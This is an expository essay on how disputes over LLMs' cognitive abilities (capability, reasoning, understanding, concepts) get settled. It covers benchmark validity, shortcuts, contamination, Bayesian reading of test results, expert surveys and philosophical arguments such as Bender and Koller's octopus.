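# When is a question about an AI system's cognitive abilities settled?

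## What it means to settle a question about a machine's abilities

Whether a machine can think, understand or reason is one of the oldest questions in artificial intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should be said to think if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no amount of successful behaviour could settle the question. The disagreement mattered little for a long time, because no machine came close to passing Turing's test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that current systems do pass it, along with many of the tests that psychologists associate with sophisticated thought in people. The argument is now about whether the processes behind the behaviour should be described in the words that people use for human minds.

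The answers now also have practical consequences. Some AI developers and some laws require stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, so somebody has to decide when a system has reached it.

### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It takes in a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the network again. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

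Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a thousand school mathematics problems scored by the percentage a model gets right. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software that passes inputs to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A model may do far better at arithmetic if its harness lets it run a program. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Even simple elicitation can matter a good deal. Scores on many tasks rise when the prompt contains a few solved examples or a request to work step by step, even though the network is unchanged.

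It is unclear where the model ends and its surroundings begin. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin count only the network itself as the model. They treat prompts, the harness and the software that picks tokens as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where an optician tests someone's eyes. They admit that this is largely a convention, and they would count a piece of surrounding software as part of the model if it stayed the same in every test. Two people who disagree about whether "the AI" can do something may simply be counting different things as the AI.

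### Capability

A single success or failure at a task doesn't settle whether a model can do it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. The program has some chance of producing any correct answer that an LLM has produced, but nobody would say that it can translate French. A model may also fail an item because of a random slip, an ambiguous question or scoring software that misreads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

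One success is stronger evidence of an ability when luck is a less plausible explanation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. The model could not have done that by guessing, but one solution doesn't show how often it would solve other problems of the same difficulty, which is what a claim of capability is normally about.

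Some researchers include reliability in their definition of a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from P(q), the probability that a model solves task q within a given computing budget. If P(q) is no higher than a tiny number ε, the task is effectively impossible for the model. If P(q) is at least δ, the model has a stable capability. If P(q) falls between the two, the model solves the task occasionally. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over many questions and many phrasings of the prompt, and counts a capability as present if the average stays significantly above a baseline τ and small changes in wording make no difference. Someone still has to choose δ or τ, and it is hard to see how one value could suit every purpose. Harding and Sharadin point out that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech, for example, may be enough to cause concern.

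Reliability alone does not settle the question either. A person who can read still has that ability in the dark, even though they cannot use it there. Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone did on a particular test. With LLMs the gap can be very wide. A model that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests may comply when a user disguises the request, so its typical behaviour is a poor guide to what it can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need more training to acquire it. Hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, may look like a missing ability, but *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) based on interviews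 with experts, raises the possibility that it reflects the incentives in training.

The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability because its answers are right. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to the next question, whatever it is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has not added anything. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark can get many questions right without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

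To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin count an output only if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. They call this "trying", without suggesting that the model has a will. They propose checking for it by varying the prompt. The answer to "what is 23 + 34" should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". They define a model as having a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a suitable range of tasks when it tries.

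To show that a model has an ability, a tester needs only one prompt and one harness that work. To show that it lacks the ability, the tester would have to know that every prompt and every harness fails, and nobody can try them all. A finding that a model can't do something is therefore always limited to the elicitation attempted, and the next tester may do better. A tester who measures how well the model does "when it tries" must also discard every output that was not an attempt. If only a handful remain, success on those few is weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims that rest on them.

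The definition also separates a model from the product that contains it. If a filter blocked every harmful answer before the user saw it, the product would lack the harmful ability, but the model would still have it, and so would anyone who obtained the model without the filter.

The definition mostly leaves out mechanism, the process inside the network that produces the behaviour. This hardly matters for addition, but it matters a great deal for understanding. Harding and Sharadin concede that their check cannot separate two abilities that would yield the same outputs under all conditions. A "genuine" grasp of meaning and a sensitivity to which words tend to occur together are plausibly two such abilities. To tell them apart, researchers may have to look inside the network and intervene on its representations, the internal states that stand for features of the input. Some critics think this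 work is unnecessary because a system trained only to predict text could not understand anything. Keller (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, replies that this confuses the process that shaped a system with the capacities it ended up with. That reply seems right, but it leaves open whether such a system does understand anything.

### How a controversy ends

Definitions alone do not end arguments. *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects studies of how controversies end, including those over nuclear power, workplace safety standards and Laetrile, a supposed cancer drug. Two of its contributors, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Ernan McMullin, tried to classify these endings. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), Beauchamp treats closure as an outcome rather than a process, so a controversy is closed once it is over, even if nobody has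 found the truth.

A dispute ends best through sound argument, when evidence and reasoning leave only one side with a defensible position. McMullin uses the word "resolution" only for this kind of ending. Geologists' long dispute over whether continents move ended that way in the 1960s, after magnetic measurements showed that new sea floor was forming and spreading. Consensus is agreement, whether or not the arguments justify it. For example, a generation before the dispute was resolved, most geologists in the United States had agreed that continents stay put.

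A controversy can also end by procedure, when people agree in advance to let some body decide. The US National Institutes of Health ran "consensus development" conferences for this purpose, including one on liver transplants. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, judged that the programme contained controversy rather than resolving it. In negotiation, the parties bargain until they reach terms they can all accept. For workers' exposure to a chemical, employers and unions may settle on a limit that neither side's toxicologists would have chosen. Sometimes people simply abandon the controversy. Biologists once argued fiercely over whether living things contain a special vital force. No single experiment ended the argument, but most of the biologists found better things to work on and dropped it.

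Someone who calls a question about AI "settled" may mean that the evidence suffices, that experts agree, or that people may act as if the matter were closed. These meanings are easy to confuse. The American geologists agreed without sufficient evidence, and a panel's verdict on a treatment can allow hospitals to use it while specialists still disagree. Whether to act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which has no bearing on whether the evidence suffices or experts agree. A company about to release a model that might help someone build a weapon has reason to act on evidence that would not satisfy a journal's referees, while a psychologist who wonders whether the same model understands chemistry can wait for stronger evidence.

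### What experts have said they believe

Agreement among experts can at least be counted. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. The survey ran from May to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its results cover the 327 respondents who had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. One statement they could accept or reject was that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

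Respondents split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing. When Michael and colleagues asked them to guess how others in the field would answer, the average guess was 49%, so respondents knew that the field was divided. Agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images or other non-text data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, in principle, measure understanding. It seems that at least some respondents believed a model could acquire an ability from text that no text-only test could reveal.

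The even split may not reflect opinion across the field. In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the field's professional association. A more representative sample might well have leaned towards no. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how the community should use the word. Some of the disagreement was surely about the word, but we can't tell from the survey how much. The survey's organisers said that a majority vote cannot resolve such issues.

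The closest successor is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which collected complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, and 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. When asked what current systems lacked, 59% ticked reasoning, 58% planning and 54% generalization, the ability to handle new kinds of data and situations. Only about a third ticked understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change from the even split in 2022.

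Opinion may have changed, but these two surveys cannot show that it has. The 2022 statement was about what some possible model could do, while the later survey asked what existing systems lack and drew on a wider mix of fields. Respondents who left a box empty did not necessarily think LLMs have that ability, since 47% left the box for embodiment empty even though a chatbot has no body. Both surveys also required a yes or no, whereas some scholars now prefer to answer in degrees. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that LLMs appear to possess "some understanding of language", a claim that people on both sides of the 2022 split might have accepted.

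Interests and careers also seem to affect the answers. In the later survey, about 77% of senior researchers said current systems were not intelligent, while about 56% of students said they were. Respondents whose goal was to create intelligent technology were more likely to say that it already existed. Reasoning models were only months old when the survey closed, so its figure for reasoning reflects early opinion.

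More recent surveys mostly ask about the future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts (LEAP). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts predicted what share of the panel would call various weaknesses a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030. The typical forecast was 30% for reasoning, 50% for generalization and 55% for metacognition, roughly a system's grasp of what it does and does not know. These are forecasts of expert opinion, but readers easily mistake them for plain probabilities. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a critic objected that the organisers had reported another such forecast that way, and the organisers then reworded their report.

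Respondents to these surveys did not agree on how to test for intelligence. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 62% said that no adequate test exists, and 37% supported tests of generalization, the most popular candidate.

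## What a passed or failed test shows

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on a reasoning benchmark correctly. Anyone who concludes that the model can reason is relying on four premises:

1. The questions measure reasoning, so the score depends on that ability and on little else.
2. No shortcut works. A shortcut is a way of passing a test without the ability that the testers want to measure.
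3. The questions were new to the model.
4. The test conditions let the ability show.

A model can pass a reasoning test without being able to reason if the test allows a shortcut or the model has seen the questions before. It can also fail despite being able to reason if the test conditions are poor. Either error can occur when the test measures something other than reasoning.

### Whether the test measures the ability

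Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Someone who designs a typing test can check it by watching people type, but nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such an attribute a construct and proposed checking a test of it the way scientists check a theory. A theory of anxiety implies that some people should have more of it than others, that certain events should raise it, and that it should accompany certain other traits. The tester checks whether the scores match these predictions. If patients with anxiety disorders score no higher than anyone else, either the test is bad, the theory is wrong or the experiment was badly run, and the tester has to work out which.

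Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability in its name. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the makers of LLM benchmarks deal with it. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an LLM screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

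About 78% of these articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Nearly every article had at least one weakness. These figures mostly reflect what the articles reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never defended it. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two of them coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

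The review's worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its makers called it useful for probing informal reasoning. Solving a problem requires understanding the wording, finding the right steps and doing the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of these. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but thought that anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning needs to justify that interpretation. They also mention AIME, a competition whose problems use convenient numbers because calculators are banned. A good score would therefore not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

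Researchers can check validity from the scores themselves, because tests of the same ability should rank models similarly and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models and compared the rankings, after setting aside eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable results. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often agreed as closely with benchmarks labelled "knowledge" as with one another. Answer format predicted the similarity of two rankings better than subject did.

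Some tests did not seem to measure what they were meant to. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other tests of bias.

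I would be careful about concluding that reasoning tests and knowledge tests measure the same thing.

 

Newer and larger models tend to do better at everything, and that alone makes rankings on different tests agree, much as height and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. Their method can still tell some things apart, since models that ranked high for refusing harmful requests tended to rank low for answering harmless ones, as expected if the two kinds of test measure different things.

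In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 scales for rating test questions. Each scale covers one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. The LLM GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. A benchmark counted as sensitive to an ability if its questions demanded a fair amount of it (a mean of at least 2) over a wide enough range (a standard deviation of at least 1). It counted as specific if every unrelated demand averaged below 2. No benchmark did well on both criteria. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, was instead sensitive to knowledge of the applied and social sciences.

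The ratings help explain why people can disagree about whether the same model reasons. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems. Both benchmarks are intended to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem needs quantitative reasoning at level 2 and logical reasoning at level 1, while the hard OlymMATH problems mostly need level 4 and sometimes level 5. The model's own level, defined as the level at which it gets half the questions right, was between 4.2 and 4.5 on the reasoning scales. It therefore passed the easy test and failed the hard one, and neither score settles whether it "can reason".

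Zhou and colleagues also used ratings on the scales to predict which questions an LLM would get right on benchmarks the predictor had never seen. Given one question the LLM answered correctly and one it got wrong, the predictor identified which was which about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is decent evidence that the scales measure something real. But the cut-offs for sensitivity and specificity are still a matter of choice, and the battery has too few good questions at level 5 or above to measure the strongest models of late 2026 well.

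### Shortcuts and familiar questions

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans often got the answer right even when strangers asked the questions, and a panel of experts who looked for trickery in 1904 found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who knew the answer and what the horse could see. Hans nearly always failed if the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, they raised their heads without noticing, and Hans stopped tapping in response.

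The panel had ruled out fraud but not unintentional cues. Hans was impressively good at reading human posture, which let him pass every arithmetic test in which the questioner knew the answer.

Language models have taken similar shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. By 2019 the best models did well on the standard benchmark, but Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that the models were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That rule usually gives the right answer on the benchmark. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), they tested the models on sentence pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The models mostly answered yes to such pairs and scored far below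 chance.

When McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data, the models did much better. They had been capable of learning the distinction, but their original training did little to require it. Those models are long obsolete, so the result isn't evidence about current LLMs. Researchers have since applied the method to arithmetic and planning.

A model can also pass because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. This contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, since they train on so much text from the web. Bean and colleagues point out that partial answers and closely related material can also help a model. They add that a popular benchmark can lose its value without any leak, because researchers keep the techniques that raise its score and drop the others. On new questions written to resemble GSM8K, scores fell significantly,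 which they regard as a likely sign of contamination.

Testers can keep some questions secret or use a program to generate new ones. They can also put a unique string in the test files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. The surest protection against memorised answers is a question that nobody has answered yet, such as the open mathematics problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

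A model that has seen a question before may have memorised the answer, but it may also have learned the subject, as a student can by practising on old exam papers. The way to find out is to test it on new questions of the same difficulty.

### Failures that hide an ability

Babies drop their favourite toys, but a baby with poor control of its hands would do this even if it knew that things fall. The dropping therefore doesn't show that babies know nothing about gravity, though psychologists might once have concluded that it did. So researchers put on puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

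The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), uses this case to argue that researchers read too much into machines' strange mistakes, because people and machines work under different constraints. A person can say that a meaningless pattern is meaningless, while an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, where "armadillo" is the best answer available. Firestone proposes three ways to make such comparisons fair: putting human-like limits on the machine, putting machine-like limits on the people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

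This argument could be used to excuse any failure. Firestone's other main example shows how to prevent that. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but they lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee they called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because Nim still failed after the researchers had identified the obstacle and removed it, the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language became stronger.

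With LLMs, the obstacle is often something the testers added to make a test harder or to make it easier to score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time, although ten sums need no more skill at arithmetic than one. In a supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that the makers of "reasoning" benchmarks often add difficulty this way, or by requiring obscure knowledge, and rarely by requiring harder reasoning.

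How testers ask a question can also affect the result. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that extra task demands can hide a model's abilities. For instance, testers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check whether it assigns the sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. To answer the question, the model must also understand the request and know what "grammatical" means. Comparing probabilities removes those demands, much as the puppet show removed the need for babies to control their hands.

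Researchers sometimes conclude from a failure that a whole type of system lacks a mechanism the task requires. Some had suggested that a vision system can solve certain visual reasoning tasks only if it has feedback connections, which send signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that these connections might not be necessary.

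### How far one result should move an opinion

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely the result was if the model has the ability and how likely it was if the model lacks it. In the following example, which uses invented figures, an observer starts with even odds that a model can reason.

The model passes an ordinary benchmark. A model that can reason would pass it with probability 0.9. Because of shortcuts and familiar questions, a model that cannot reason would still pass with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the observer's new probability that the model can reason:

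(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The observer has learned very little. Now the model takes a controlled variant, with new questions on which the known shortcuts give wrong answers. It is harder, so a model that can reason passes with probability 0.8, but a model that cannot reason passes with probability only 0.05. The model passes again:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.48 / 0.50 = 96%

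If the system had failed the variant, the observer's probability would have dropped from 60% to 24%. It would take eight independent passes on ordinary benchmarks to raise the probability as much as these two tests did. The passes probably would not be independent, since a shortcut that works on one benchmark may well work on the others.

Suppose instead that the model's first test is a well-controlled one and that it fails. A model that cannot reason would fail with probability 0.95. But the testers made little effort at elicitation, so a model that can reason would also fail half the time:

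(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 34%

That is weak evidence from a test the model failed outright. If elicitation were good enough that an able model would fail only one time in ten, the same failure would lower the figure to about 10%.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. The hardest to estimate is the chance that a model without the ability would pass, because there is no agreed set of such models to try the test on. I suspect many arguments about LLMs are really about this probability.

 

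Two observers can draw different conclusions from the same score on the ordinary benchmark if they disagree about how likely a model that can't reason is to pass. Suppose both start out 50% sure that the model can reason, and both think a model that can reason would pass with probability 0.9. An observer who thinks a model that can't reason would also pass with probability 0.9 learns nothing from a pass, while one who puts that probability at 0.1 ends up 90% sure that the model can reason.

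### Methods from the study of animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't ask their subjects how they got an answer, so they have learned to rule out shortcuts by experiment. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should adapt these methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure its cognition.

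Exams written for people can be an unreliable guide to a machine's abilities. Bar examiners don't test whether candidates can follow a conversation or notice an obvious contradiction, because nearly every human candidate can do both. That may not be true of machines, so a machine's mark may be much weaker evidence of how it would do as a lawyer than the same mark earned by a person.

The best-known control, the one that exposed Clever Hans, is to make sure the subject can't get the answer from the experimenter. An LLM can't see anyone's posture, but the wording of a question may reveal the answer. One way to check is to hide the part of the question that a model should need. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues did this with a language inference benchmark. They trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it chose the right one of three labels about 67% of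 the time. Without the first sentence, it could not have been judging whether one implied the other.

Animal researchers also switch to unfamiliar objects and look at the animal's first response, before rewards can teach it what to do. The equivalent for an LLM is a new kind of question with no solved examples in the prompt. Researchers also build control tasks in which following the suspected cue gives the wrong answer, as McCoy and colleagues did with overlapping words. And they study mistakes, since a subject that has the ability will often make different ones from a subject that uses a shortcut.

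AI researchers have some advantages over those who study chimpanzees. They can run the same model thousands of times from an identical starting state, and they can look inside it. But an LLM, unlike a chimpanzee, has probably been trained on a great deal of developmental psychology. In one classic test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look. A model that answers "the basket" may only be repeating a story that appeared many times in its training data, so the published version is nearly useless for testing an LLM.

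The human side of the comparison needs controls too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated view of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI have been very sceptical about machine performance but have hardly examined the human performance they compare it with. People also misread questions, fall for irrelevant details and repeat what they have memorised. A researcher who marks a model down for changing its answer when the wording changes should find out how often people do the same.

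### When "pattern matching" is an explanation

Sceptics often say that a model which passes a test was merely matching patterns in its training data. Defenders of LLMs can reply that this is a rival explanation only if it predicts specific failures. Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans, that the horse was watching the questioner, predicted that the horse would fail when the questioner did not know the answer, and it did. The word-overlap explanation predicted which sentences the models would get wrong, and even which wrong answer they would give.

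The claim that a model is "just pattern matching" does not by itself predict whether the model will pass a test. Someone who makes this claim can explain a pass by saying the pattern was in the training data, and a failure by saying it was missing. They never commit to the probability, used in the worked example, that a model without the ability would pass. If they raise that probability after every success, no result can change their mind.

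This reply seems right, but it applies equally to anyone who says that a model "really understands" and blames every failure on a bad prompt. The sceptic can also make a more definite prediction. If a model depends on close matches to its training data, it should do worse on unusual questions than on familiar ones of equal difficulty. Researchers could test this using Zhou and colleagues' scale for how unusual a question is. They would need to test people on the same questions, because people also tend to do better with familiar material.

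## Having concepts

A child has the concept of a dog by anyone's standard if she can sort toy dogs from toy cats, remember what a dog is when none is around, and point to the right animal in the street. People who have one of these abilities usually have the others, so in everyday life nobody has to say which of them matters. An LLM can have some without the others, and many disputes about whether a model "has concepts" are between people with different abilities in mind.

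Some people say a system has a concept if it can use the concept correctly. For example, it has the concept of a haiku if it can tell haikus from other poems, write one and repair a faulty one. The evidence is how the system performs on varied tasks with new examples. The usual worries apply here too, since the system may be relying on shortcuts or may have seen similar questions before.

Others take having the concept of a haiku to mean that something inside the system represents haikus and that the system's answers about haikus depend on it. Behaviour is only indirect evidence for this. Researchers have to find the internal state and alter it to see whether the answers change, because a state that is active whenever haikus come up may still play no part in the answers.

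Still others take having a concept to mean reference, the connection between a concept and the things it is about. A test score can't establish that connection, since two systems might give the same answers while only one of them refers to anything. The answer depends on how the system acquired the word and what contact it has had with the world, and judging it requires a theory of which kinds of contact count.

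### The octopus argument

The best-known case against LLMs concerns reference. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict one islander's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and impersonates that islander to the other.

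The octopus manages small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it sends back the kind of praise it has seen before. Finally, when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

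The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey. These intents concern something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, such as marks on a page or characters in a file.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out how expressions relate to anything outside language.
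4. So a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

The octopus is meant to support premise 3. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on a huge collection of programs in the language Java but never shown what any program does when it runs. They say it would be absurd to expect the model to run one. Colleagues objected that real collections of code include unit tests, which state the output a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get some of the meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. It isn't obvious why a learner couldn't pick up that ability from the code, as it picks up everything else.

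Bender and Koller also predicted that, however much text the octopus had seen, its use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone who understands it. When they asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for help fending off a bear with some sticks, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot readily gives sensible advice when asked the same thing.

That doesn't refute the argument, because its conclusion covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from images or other data that link words to something else. Developers now train leading models on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code. Still, the advice about bears is no longer a convincing example of what text can't teach.

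Bender and Koller named a result that would seem to contradict their argument. Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any paired sentences. If these became as accurate as systems trained on paired translations, they would seem to have learned meaning from form. But Bender and Koller said their argument would then imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that reply is allowed, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against their conclusion.

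### Replies to the octopus

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny premise 1. They say Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Postage stamps exist, but someone who has only seen paper ones would still recognise one made of glass, or a chemical one used by intelligent ants. Roughly, something is a stamp because it is paid for and attached to a letter to get the letter delivered.

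This is a version of conceptual role theory, the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They agree that the octopus could not find a coconut, but they compare it to a person who doesn't know that water is H2O and so couldn't identify water by its chemistry. Such a person still has a concept of water, though an incomplete one.

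They also give a reason to think that text carries a lot of information about these relations. People used their concepts to write the text, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from it, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite work showing that a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, roughly which colours are close to which. Given a few examples that matched words to real colours, LLMs could match the rest. If this holds widely, knowing how words relate may be fairly close to knowing what they refer to.

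The reply has critics. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require a thinker to be sensitive to what follows from what and to how concepts combine, as well as to which concepts are similar. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply even for the word "and", which should be its easiest case because "and" refers to no object and many philosophers think a few rules of inference fix its meaning. The paper maintains that the word is still meaningless when an LLM produces it.

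A different reply accepts that words need a connection to the world but denies premise 3. Philosophers influenced by Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke think that people often refer to things through a chain of earlier speakers. Most people who mention the Andromeda galaxy, for example, have never seen it and could not find it in the sky. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that LLMs may inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from. This reply depends on whether learning from a community's text makes a system a participant in its language or leaves it an eavesdropper, like the octopus, and experiments seem unlikely to decide that.

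In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described a field split between people who thought LLMs understood language and people who thought they could not. They reduced the dispute to three questions, which fit the different meanings of "having a concept" quite well. The first, about reference, is whether talk of understanding is a category error because a model associates words only with other words. The second, about representation, is whether models build anything like the concepts that people rely on. The third, about use, is whether enormous systems of correlations could match human understanding in practice without such concepts.

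Mitchell and Krakauer set a high standard for representation. For them, a concept is a mental model that includes knowledge of causes, and people use it to predict, explain and consider what would have happened otherwise. They thought the LLMs of the time lacked such concepts, although they were open to calling what LLMs do a new form of understanding. They also thought existing tests were inadequate. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a benchmark about arguments, in which words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When researchers added altered items to make those words unhelpful, BERT did no better than guessing.

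### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how language models use concepts. They start from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake.

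"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having f*. A model shows potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. Whether an LLM can pass a keystone without having the concept depends on whether LLMs misunderstand things in the ways people do.

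In the main experiment, a correct definition was the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then failed to write a verse that followed it.

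Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 55% for classification, 40% for generation and 40% for editing, counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly. They doubled the classification error rate because guessing gets half of those questions right, so 100% would mean no better than chance. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples.
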